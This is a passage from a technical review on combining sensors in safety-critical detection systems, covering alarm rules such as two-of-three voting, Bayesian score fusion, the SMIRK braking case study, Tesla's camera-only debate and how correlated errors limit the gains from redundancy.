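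Faults that compound each other can look like ordinary variation in the scene. For example, a worn lidar scanner in fog produces blind spots that come and go, and a check designed to detect wear or fog alone may not detect the two together.

How much protection the second sensor loses depends on the design. If the yard vehicle has separate channels and either can stop it, a frozen camera leaves the radar working, and a lidar that is 35 centimetres off will still stop the vehicle for most people in its path. The same faults can do more damage in a single network that merges the raw data. Separate channels can still fail together if, for example, they take their timestamps from the same faulty clock.

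The review bases its conclusion on published studies and engineering reasoning, and does not count how often these faults occur in service. It derives the synergistic faults by combining single ones, and its simulated severities have not been calibrated against damaged sensors. It still gives good reason to monitor each sensor as well as add another. It suggests comparing the sensors with one another to find calibration errors, tracking each sensor's health to find wear and dirt, and checking timestamps and frame order to find software faults.

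### Measured gains from added sensors

In recent tests, the clearest benefit of combining sensors is fewer false alarms. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) tested a passive infrared motion sensor, the kind that switches on a porch light, to detect intrusions on railway tracks. Alone, the sensor detected every intrusion but also produced 39 false triggers in 40 events. The researchers then added an ultrasonic sensor, which measures distance with sound.

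With a strict rule for combining the two sensors, the false triggers disappeared, but the detection rate fell to 85%. A rule that weighted each reading by its confidence raised detection to 95%, also without false triggers. The pair therefore missed intrusions that the motion sensor had caught on its own, which is a poor trade if a miss means a collision. The test was also small, and zero false triggers in 40 events is compatible with a true false-trigger rate of about 7%. Because these are simple sensors, the figures can't be used to predict how much a learned detector would gain.

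*Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (2026) measured the effect of a disturbance that reaches every sensor at once in heart monitoring. It injected brief false signals into recordings from 20 people and checked whether sensors of mechanical movement, including a heart sound sensor, would reject them. One such sensor let through an average of 22.3% of the false signals, two 14.5%, three 11.6% and four 10.4%, so the fourth added very little. Most of the signals that got through probably coincided with a real heartbeat, which every sensor records.

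The researchers then added bursts of disturbance to the mechanical sensors. When each sensor had its own 50% chance of a burst, using four sensors instead of one cut the share of false signals admitted from 54.5% to 27.7%. When every sensor received a burst, the share stayed near 97% no matter how many sensors they used. The equivalent on the yard vehicle would be mud across the whole front bumper.

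A team should also check how much it can reduce errors without a second sensor. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested a camera-based fire detector on 49 video clips, 24 with fire or smoke and 25 without. Requiring a detection to persist over time reduced the number of clips with a false alarm from 13 to one, and the system still detected 23 of the 24 clips with fire or smoke. This works because many false alarms come and go while a fire keeps burning, so it would not help with the signpost.

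For detecting people, most recent studies combine visible and thermal images. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Dual-Spectrum Image Fusion Methods* (2025) used images from a university campus to compare detection on merged images with detection on each camera's images alone. With nearly all the merging methods, pedestrian detection was significantly more accurate than with either camera alone. The average gain can be modest, though. In *Complementary Object Detection*, Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023) combined the outputs of several detection approaches for driving and improved on the best single approach by 3%.

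An average over all images is a poor measure of how well the detector works in the conditions for which the makers bought the second sensor. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) reports miss rates separately for day and night, which is more useful, but its main figures exclude pedestrians who are small in the image or mostly hidden. *NatureFusion* (2026) comes closer to what the yard's makers need. It measures the percentage of pedestrians missed in visible images that the detector finds after the thermal images are merged in. This corresponds to the 72 in 100 for the thermal camera in the yard example. The measure does not count people the detector found in the visible image but missed in the merged one, so the makers would have to count those separately.

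Even a well-chosen pair of sensors can give poor results with the wrong threshold. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a radar finds a possible obstacle and a camera then checks that part of the image. The system braked in all 33 staged threats, but also in all three sessions without a threat. The researchers had set the camera's threshold low to avoid misses. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but they show that the camera's check was not strict enough to reject every false detection.

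### The dispute over camera-only cars

Car makers disagree about whether a second type of sensor is worth having. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Other developers, including the robotaxi company Waymo, also use lidar, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Mobileye pairs a camera channel with a separate radar and lidar channel.

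Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave his reasons in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", meaning the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far useful information stands out from random error. He also wrote that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to as well. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) also attributes to him the argument that conflicting sensor data confuses the system and is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. This is weak evidence because the source is an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site.

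The objection describes a real difficulty, because a car with both radar and cameras must choose between them when they disagree, and a car with only cameras never has to. Suppose a car is driving at 120 km/h towards a steel bridge, and the radar reports an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road. If the car relies on the radar, it may brake hard for nothing with traffic close behind, but if it always relies on the camera, the radar is useless.

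Removing the radar ends its disagreements with the camera, but the camera can still be wrong. In fog, a radar signal indicating an obstacle on an apparently empty road may be the only sign that the camera has stopped working properly. Extra information cannot make an ideal system worse, because the system could ignore the radar whenever it was unreliable. Real software is not ideal, so Musk may well have been right about the radar and software Tesla had in 2021. That conclusion might not hold for a newer radar with finer resolution, or for software that takes the weather into account.

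The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in poor visibility since October 2024. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is often the last stage before a recall.

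NHTSA found that the system's performance degrades significantly in glare and airborne particles. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Jalopnik quotes a finding that in other crashes under similar conditions, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency had linked nine crashes to the problem and was examining six more. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine.

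These findings show that a camera-only system can fail to detect that its view of the road is obscured, but they don't show how many of the crashes a radar would have prevented. The nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate without knowing the distance driven in poor visibility, and NHTSA's findings don't compare Tesla's cars with cars that have more sensors. The agency is mainly examining whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. Tesla might be able to fix failures in detection or warning with better software.

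More direct evidence may exist inside Tesla. In July 2026 the agency asked the company for records connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Electrek. The same article claims that Musk privately accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no available radar was good enough. The document's title and a third-hand account of a private message don't establish what Tesla's tests found.

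The case against a second sensor is weaker for the yard vehicle than for a car on a motorway. The yard vehicle moves slowly and has no fast traffic behind it, so it can usually stop safely when its sensors disagree. Each unnecessary stop still counts towards the operator's limit of one every ten hours.

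## Choosing the rule that combines the sensors

Suppose the makers fit the yard vehicle with a radar channel and a thermal channel. Each misses 0.02 of the people it encounters and raises a false alarm in 0.002 of empty windows. Both rates are twice the camera channel's. The makers can still meet both targets with these sensors, but only if they choose the right rule for combining the reports into one decision about whether to stop.

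### Counting reports

The simplest rules count how many channels report a person. Take two channels with miss probabilities *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and false alarm probabilities *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. If the vehicle stops when either channel reports, it misses a person only when both channels do. In an empty window, it keeps going only when both stay silent. With independent errors,

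misses = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>, and false alarms = 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>), or roughly *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>

If the vehicle stops only when both channels report, the two formulas change places:

misses = 1 − (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>), or roughly *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>, and false alarms = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>

Independence has to hold twice here, once among encounters and once among empty windows. (The replayed encounters from the foggy yard already suggest that it doesn't, since the radar missed 19 of the 100 people the camera missed and independence predicts two. The formulas are easier to correct once they are in place.)

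A *k*-of-*n* alarm rule covers everything in between. The vehicle stops when at least *k* of its *n* channels report a person, so it misses someone when at least *n* − *k* + 1 channels do. If all the channels have the same miss probability *m* and false alarm probability *f*,

misses = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *m*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *m*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

false alarms = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *f*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *f*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

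For small probabilities the first term of each sum dominates. Two of three then gives about 3*m*² misses and 3*f*² false alarms, so both rates fall. The yard vehicle's channels are unequal, so the makers add up the combinations one by one. With 1,000 empty windows an hour, they get:

| Vehicle stops if a person is reported by | Misses per encounter | False stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.01 | 1 |
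| Camera or radar | 0.0002 | 3 |
| Camera and radar | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Any of the three | 0.000004 | 5 |
| At least two of the three | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.000004 |
| Target | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Only the two-of-three rule meets both targets. Its margin on misses is thin, and half of its misses occur when the camera detects the person but the radar and thermal channels, which are both worse, do not. Its margin on false stops is much wider, so the makers could lower all three thresholds to make each channel miss fewer people. Even if each channel then raised three times as many false alarms, the vehicle would make only about 0.07 false stops an hour.

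A threshold that suits one rule is therefore usually wrong for the other. To meet both targets with the "camera or radar" rule, the makers could let each channel miss about 3% of people, but each could raise a false alarm in only 1 in 20,000 empty windows, which is a twentieth of the camera's current rate and a fortieth of the radar's. If the rule required both channels to detect a person, each could raise a false alarm in 1% of empty windows but could miss only 1 person in 2,000. Better detectors might be able to meet either set of limits.

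The makers also have to decide what happens when a channel breaks. In *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of rules for networks of sensors, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) point out that the threshold on the count must change when reports are missing. If the thermal camera fails and the software counts the missing report as a "no", the two-of-three rule requires both the other camera and the radar to report, which results in 30 times the permitted misses. If the software lowers the requirement to one report, the vehicle makes three false stops an hour. Neither setting meets both targets at full speed, so the vehicle should probably slow down or stop work until someone repairs the thermal camera.

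### Conflicting uses of "k out of n"

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) defines a k-out-of-n rule as above, by the number of sensors that report the event. Other writers count the wrong signals needed to cause an error. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) describes the "any channel" rule as 1-out-of-N when the event is absent, because one wrong signal causes an error, but as N-out-of-N when the event is present, because an error then requires every signal to be wrong. Reliability engineers use "k-out-of-n" both for systems that work while at least *k* parts work and for systems that fail once *k* parts have failed.

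An engineer who reads "2 out of 2" in the wrong sense could build "camera and radar" where the designer meant "camera or radar", and the vehicle would miss about 150 times as many people. "Majority" is ambiguous too. *A Game-Theoretic Approach* sets *k* at half of *n*, while Abdelkader and colleagues require more than half. With four channels that have the radar's error rates, the first rule misses 0.00003 of encounters and the second misses 0.002. It is safer to write the rule out in words and then test it with every combination of reports.

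### Weighing reports and scores

Counting treats every report alike, although a report from the camera is better evidence than one from the radar. The likelihood ratio measures how much better. It is the probability of getting a particular report when a person is there, divided by the probability of getting it when nobody is. For a camera report this is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, and for a radar report 0.98 ÷ 0.002, or 490. Silence is evidence as well, with a ratio of about 0.01 for the camera and 0.02 for the radar. (These figures treat an encounter as a single window.) If errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

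| Camera | Radar | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a person | Reports a person | 485,000 |
| Reports a person | Silent | 20 |
| Silent | Reports a person | 5 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.0002 |

The vehicle stops when the combined ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold above 20, it stops only if both the camera and the radar send a yes. With a threshold below 5, it stops if either does. With any threshold in between, it stops whenever the camera sends a yes, regardless of the radar. None of these rules meets both targets, so weighting the two channels is not enough when each sends only yes or no.

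Engineers call this method the Chair–Varshney rule and usually add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. Abdelkader and colleagues describe it as the best possible rule for yes-or-no reports that are independent and have known error rates. The last condition is a drawback because, as *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) notes, the weighted rule needs each detector's own error rates and simple counting does not.

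With all three of the yard vehicle's channels, the extra work gains nothing. The weakest pair of reports, from radar and thermal with no report from the camera, has a combined ratio of about 2,400, and the strongest single report has a ratio of 0.4. Any threshold between those figures gives the same rule as requiring two of three reports. The best rule changes if the added channels are poor. If the radar and thermal channels each missed 30% of people and raised false alarms in 5% of windows, a camera report on its own would have a ratio of about 99, and radar and thermal reports without the camera would have a ratio of only 2, so the vehicle should follow the camera.

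Separate channels lose much of the evidence before any of these rules is applied, because the camera channel may discard a faint shape and the radar channel a faint echo. Suppose each of these signs is 15 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when no one is. Together they have a ratio of 225, which is much stronger evidence than a camera report that the radar contradicts. But if both channels send "no", the combined ratio becomes 0.0002. Sending scores instead avoids this loss, and even a few levels, such as "nothing", "weak" and "strong", would recover part of it. The channels stay separate, so the makers get some of the benefit of a single merged network without merging the raw data.

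Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, tested ways of combining scores from a visible and a thermal camera. Their own method follows from Bayes' rule if the two cameras' signals are independent once we know whether a person is there. Writing each score as odds (a score of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1),

combined odds = camera odds × thermal odds ÷ prior odds

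The prior odds are the odds that a person is present before looking at either image, and dividing by them avoids counting them twice. With even prior odds, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to 0.90. Averaging the scores gives 0.75, which ranks a person detected by both cameras below a person detected by only one camera with a score of 0.85.

The main test used KAIST, a public set of paired street images, and left out pedestrians who were partly hidden or very small. The figures below are the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image.

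| Method | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera alone | 14.6 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Average of the scores | 21.5 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Higher of the scores | 13.3 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Bayes' rule | 9.9 | 5.4 | 8.5 |

Averaging was a little worse than using either camera alone, but taking the higher score nearly halved the misses. Bayes' rule did better still, and Chen and colleagues found that a learned method of combining the scores was only slightly better than their formula. Detectors have improved since 2021, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the miss rates.

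The formula requires scores that behave like probabilities. About 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 should contain a person, but many networks give scores that are too high. Chen and colleagues found it crucial to correct the scores first, particularly when the detectors came from different developers. They also found that assuming even prior odds worked well on their data. A yard team should check whether that assumption suits its own data, because two scores of 0.4 combine to 0.31 with even prior odds, but to more than 0.99 if the scores already account for people being present in only one window in a thousand.

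When one camera produces no box, Chen and colleagues use the other camera's score unchanged. This treats the missing box as no information, which is right if the camera has failed. The Chair–Varshney rule counts a missing box as evidence that nobody is there, which is right if the camera is working and has a clear view. A vehicle has to distinguish these two cases, but it can't do so from a yes-or-no signal alone.

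### Matching reports to the same object

The two-of-three rule requires two channels to report the same person. If the camera mistakes a signpost for a person while the radar picks up a reflection from a trailer on the other side of the lane, the two false alarms don't count as confirmation. The "camera or radar" rule doesn't require reports to be matched, because one is enough to stop the vehicle.

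When two cameras produce aligned images, software can compare the boxes from each. Chen and colleagues start with the highest-scoring box and collect every box that overlaps it by more than half of their combined area. They merge the best one from each camera, then repeat with the remaining boxes. Without merging, one person produces several boxes, the extra ones count as false detections, and the average miss rate at the same nine settings rises to 32.7%.

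A radar gives a distance and a direction instead of a box, so the yard vehicle has to compare positions on the ground. Suppose it treats two reports as the same person if they are within half a metre of each other. At 10 metres, a thermal camera turned by two degrees misplaces a person by 35 centimetres, which is within that limit. But if the thermal image is also a tenth of a second older than the radar reading, the vehicle has moved half a metre closer between the two. The reports are then about 60 centimetres apart, and the software counts two people with one report each. Widening the limit to 3 metres would fix this, but the software would also count the signpost and a nearby reflection as one person with two reports.

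Matching errors count toward the error target like any others. The two-of-three rule misses 0.0008 of encounters and the target is 0.001, so failed matches can cause the system to miss about two more people in 10,000 before it exceeds the target.

### Waiting, slowing and stopping

Confirmation also takes time. The "camera or radar" rule acts on the first report, while the two-of-three rule has to wait for a second. If the radar detects someone at 10 metres and the next sensor to do so is the camera at 4, a vehicle using the two-of-three rule acts at 4 metres, which is too late with a loaded trailer. The makers must therefore apply the same deadline to every channel when they count its misses.

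Some designs also accept a detection only after it appears in several images in a row. At 5 metres per second, the yard vehicle must detect a person at least 4.6 metres away. If its sensors take ten images a second and the software waits for five detections instead of one, the reaction time grows by 0.4 seconds and the distance to 6.6 metres. The vehicle then can't stop in time for someone who steps out 6 metres ahead. It could keep the old distance by slowing to 3.9 metres per second. Waiting for five detections would remove brief false alarms, but not persistent ones such as the signpost.

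A graded response reduces the need for this choice. The vehicle could slow to 2 metres per second when one channel reports a person and stop when a second one does. At that speed it needs only about 1.1 metres to stop, so it has time to wait for more images.

With the camera and radar alone, such a vehicle would slow down unnecessarily about three times an hour but would hardly ever stop for nothing. It would fail to react at all in 0.0002 of encounters. In another 0.03 it would slow down without stopping, and the safety of the design depends on how many of these end in a collision. At full speed, one missed person in ten is hit. To keep within the collision limit, slowing down would have to reduce that to about one in 370. This might be achievable, since a slow vehicle gives its sensors many more chances to detect the person and gives the person more time to move, but the makers would have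 to show it. Safety would be much easier to show with three channels, because the two-of-three rule meets the collision limit without any help from slowing down. The operator would have to accept about five unnecessary slowdowns an hour.

### SMIRK, a braking system that needs every check to agree

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete example of a combined system, with its code, data and safety argument, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system meant to stop a car for pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a driving simulator.

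When the radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep moving as they are. If that is less than four seconds, a learned detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This network has learned to compress and rebuild the training images, so a large error in the rebuilt image suggests something unfamiliar. The software then applies a set of simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. The car brakes only if every check passes, and it always brakes at full power.

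SMIRK therefore uses an "all" rule, so it misses any person whom even one stage rejects. Borg and colleagues accept this because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed, but can do almost nothing if the car suddenly brakes for something that isn't there. The yard vehicle has no driver, so the same reasoning would lead its makers away from an "all" rule.

The main limits on errors apply to the camera side of the system:

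- It must identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It may miss at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, it may miss a pedestrian no more than once.

These limits apply only to objects that the radar has already detected. Borg and colleagues give no miss rate for the radar, so we can't calculate a limit for the whole system. If the radar missed 2% of pedestrians and the camera side missed the full 7% it is allowed, an "all" rule would miss about 9%.

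A separate team tested the camera side on images of simulated people who had not appeared in training. The table shows the counts within 80 metres, from about 158,000 images.

| | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the limit allows. The added check brought them within the limit but multiplied the misses by 14, adding nine missed pedestrians for each false detection it removed. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but they compare the last row with a limit of 3%, while the requirement as written allows only 1%. The combination exceeds that 1% limit, although the detector alone meets it.

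The breakdown by type of person is more worrying for a freight yard. About nine in ten of the additional misses were images of men, and the only adult man in the test set was a construction worker. The men in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected the worker because of his clothing. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection at the start can make it miss a person for the entire encounter.

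In the simulator, the whole system braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds. It never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in another 13 scenarios. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The system also did well in repeats of the scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances.

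These conditions are easy for a combination of sensors. The scenarios take place in clear daylight with at most one person on the road, so the software hardly ever has to work out which radar echo belongs to which pedestrian, and every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. Even without those limits, 25 successes in 25 attempts would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 11%.

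## How shared errors reduce the benefit

If the yard vehicle's camera and radar erred independently, both would miss the same person in 2 of every 10,000 encounters. In the foggy yard, both missed the person in 19 of every 10,000.

### Measuring how often errors coincide

Error correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two channels' errors occur together. Independent errors have a correlation of zero. To calculate it, the makers score each channel 1 for every encounter it misses and 0 for every encounter it detects. The average score is the channel's miss rate, *m*, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The covariance is the rate at which both channels miss, minus the rate *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> that independence predicts. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, *ρ*. Rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

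both miss = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

The standard deviation is about 0.0995 for the camera and 0.14 for the radar. With a correlation of 0.1, the first term is 0.0002 and the second is 0.0014, so the two channels miss together in about 0.0016 of encounters. The "camera or radar" rule then misses eight times as many people as it would if the errors were independent. Its miss rate exceeds the target of 0.001 at any correlation above about 0.06. The count from the foggy yard corresponds to a correlation of 0.12.

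With a correlation of 0.1, the radar misses 16% of the people the camera misses, instead of the 2% it would miss if their errors were independent. Correlation matters more as the channels improve. For two channels with the same low miss rate *m* and correlation *ρ*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic simplify the formula for their joint miss rate to roughly *ρm* + *m*² in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* When *m* is much smaller than *ρ*, the correlation term *ρm* makes up most of the total.

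| Miss rate of each channel | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, correlation 0.01 | Both miss, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 0.0001 |

With a correlation of 0.01, a second channel can't reduce misses by more than a factor of 100, however good both channels are. Gottschalk and his co-authors remark that correlations this low are rare in nature, and a team that claims one needs a lot of data to prove it.

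False alarms can coincide too. If the vehicle stops only when the camera and radar both report a person, it would make 0.002 false stops an hour with independent false alarms. With a correlation of 0.1 between their false alarms, it would make 0.14, which is over the limit of 0.1 an hour. The makers therefore need to measure two correlations for each pair of channels, one when people are present and one when the path is empty.

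Calculating the combined error rate for three channels requires more information than for two, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three err together. If misses had a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of the yard vehicle's channels, the two-of-three rule would miss between 0.24% and 0.55% of encounters. Even the lower rate is more than twice the target.

### Why some encounters defeat several channels

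A correlation measures shared errors but does not explain why they occur. The usual explanation comes from two models of software reliability. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies these models to the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Both models assume that some tasks are harder than others. The difficulty of a task for a given channel is the probability that the channel fails on it.

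Let *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> be the difficulties of one kind of encounter for two channels. If their misses are independent among encounters of that kind, both miss with probability *θ*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub>. Averaging over all kinds of encounter, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

both miss = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub>)

The covariance is positive when encounters that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Both channels do worse in fog, so their errors can be correlated over a whole year even if they are independent within fog and within clear air.

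Eckhardt and Lee published the first model of shared errors in 1985. It assumes that separate teams write programs for the same task and that any given input is equally difficult for every team. The covariance between two programs' failures then equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, the two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Two cameras of the same type with separately trained networks would probably come close to meeting the assumption of equal difficulty.

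Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the difficulty of each input differ between programs, because different teams may use different methods. Their version suits a camera and a radar better. The covariance can be negative, which means that encounters that are hard for one channel tend to be easier than average for the other. Two sensors with this property are complementary, and together they miss fewer people than independent channels would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case even when the covariance is positive.

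Bishop and colleagues also note that if one channel's difficulty never varies, the covariance is zero and the two channels fail independently, however much the other's difficulty varies. A radar that missed 2% of people in every condition would fail independently of the camera, even if the camera missed nearly everyone in fog. A sensor with steady performance may therefore complement the camera better than one with a lower average miss rate that performs badly in the camera's worst conditions.

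### A few hard encounters in the yard

Suppose that 5% of the yard vehicle's encounters are hard for all three channels, perhaps because the person is crouching in fog. The channels' overall miss rates stay the same, and their errors are independent within the hard encounters and within the rest.

| | Hard encounters (5%) | Other encounters (95%) | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 0.10 | 0.0053 | 0.01 |
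| Radar misses | 0.20 | 0.0105 | 0.02 |
| Thermal camera misses | 0.20 | 0.0105 | 0.02 |
| Camera and radar both miss | 0.02 | 0.00006 | 0.00105 |
| At least two of the three miss | 0.072 | 0.00022 | 0.0038 |

The camera and radar now miss the same person about five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The two-of-three rule misses nearly four times as many people as the target allows, so no alarm rule meets both targets any longer. The correlations that cause this are small, at 0.06 between the camera and each of the other two channels and 0.09 between the radar and the thermal camera.

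Hard encounters account for half of each channel's misses but about 95% of the cases that both the camera and radar miss. Improving average performance would therefore help little unless the detector also improved on these encounters. Halving all three miss rates in the hard group would lower the two-of-three rule's miss rate to about 0.0012, which is still slightly too high. If the makers could keep the vehicle out of hard conditions, the rule would miss only 0.00022 of the remaining encounters.

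Suppose instead that the sensors are complementary, so that the camera's hard encounters are the 5% that happen in darkness and the radar's are a different 5%, with people standing against steel trailers. Each channel's miss rates in its hard and easy encounters stay the same. The fraction of encounters that both channels miss is then about 0.00016, compared with 0.0002 for independent errors. Separating the hard cases improves on independence by less than a quarter, whereas sharing them made the result five times worse. A claim of independence is therefore much more likely to be far too optimistic than far too cautious.

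The result also depends on how finely the makers sort their encounters. Suppose half of the 5% took place in thick fog, where the camera missed 18% of people and the radar 36%, and the other half in thin fog, where they missed 2% and 4%. Each sensor's average miss rate for the hard group is unchanged, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.00105 to about 0.0017. Bishop and colleagues warn that their own calculations are too optimistic if difficulty varies within a group.

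Bishop and colleagues also show what to do when one channel's miss rate in each condition is unknown. Engineers could estimate how often the reactor's hardware would fail for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software. Bishop and colleagues assume the worst distribution, assigning as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of demand that the other channel's hardware handles worst, then any left over to the next worst, and so on.

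The yard's makers could do the same if they knew how the radar performed in each condition but had only an overall miss rate for the camera. In the worst case, all the camera's misses fall among the hard encounters, where the radar misses 20% of people. Both sensors then miss the person in 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, of encounters. This is twice the target, but it is a usable upper limit if the sensors' errors are independent within each group. The makers could therefore aim to show that the radar misses no more than 10% of people in any condition, which would be enough for the pair to meet its target however the camera's misses are distributed.

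### The experiment that cast doubt on independence

Engineers once hoped to get reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The promised reliability of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

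Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

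Six of the program versions never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

Individual pairs of programs could be much worse. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed in all of those cases. The second program failed only 936 times in all, so if their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. The correlation between their errors is about 0.59.

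Some of the shared failures came from different people making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not trace these mistakes to the specification. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

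Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program in their experiment and said that other applications might give different results. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work anyway, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Interest in the method has recently returned because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

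*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that separately developed versions of software do improve reliability, though nobody agrees by how much. The experiment does not contradict this. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but the certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

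Littlewood and colleagues distinguish differences in how people build versions of a system, differences in the finished products, and differences in when those products fail. Only differences in when they fail directly reduce joint failures. For the yard vehicle, buying the camera and radar software from different suppliers means that the software is built differently and probably that the finished products differ. Recordings of the same encounters through both channels are much better evidence of differences in when the channels fail.

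### Shared errors in neural networks

Neural networks learn from data instead of following a programmer's reasoning, so they might avoid the mistakes that programmers share. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that identified either handwritten letters or the subjects of small photographs. They varied the training images, the networks' design and the method of setting their initial weights, the numbers that training then adjusts.

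Changing the design or the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Training the two networks on separate images lowered it but made each network less accurate. The values in the last column below come from applying the correlation formula to these results, assuming the two networks in each pair are equally accurate.

| Task and training images | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
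|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same images | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, same images | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Photographs, separate images | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |

Separate training images therefore did not reduce joint errors. The lower correlation made up for the lower accuracy for letters, but not for photographs. A team that reports a lower correlation should also report the joint error rate.

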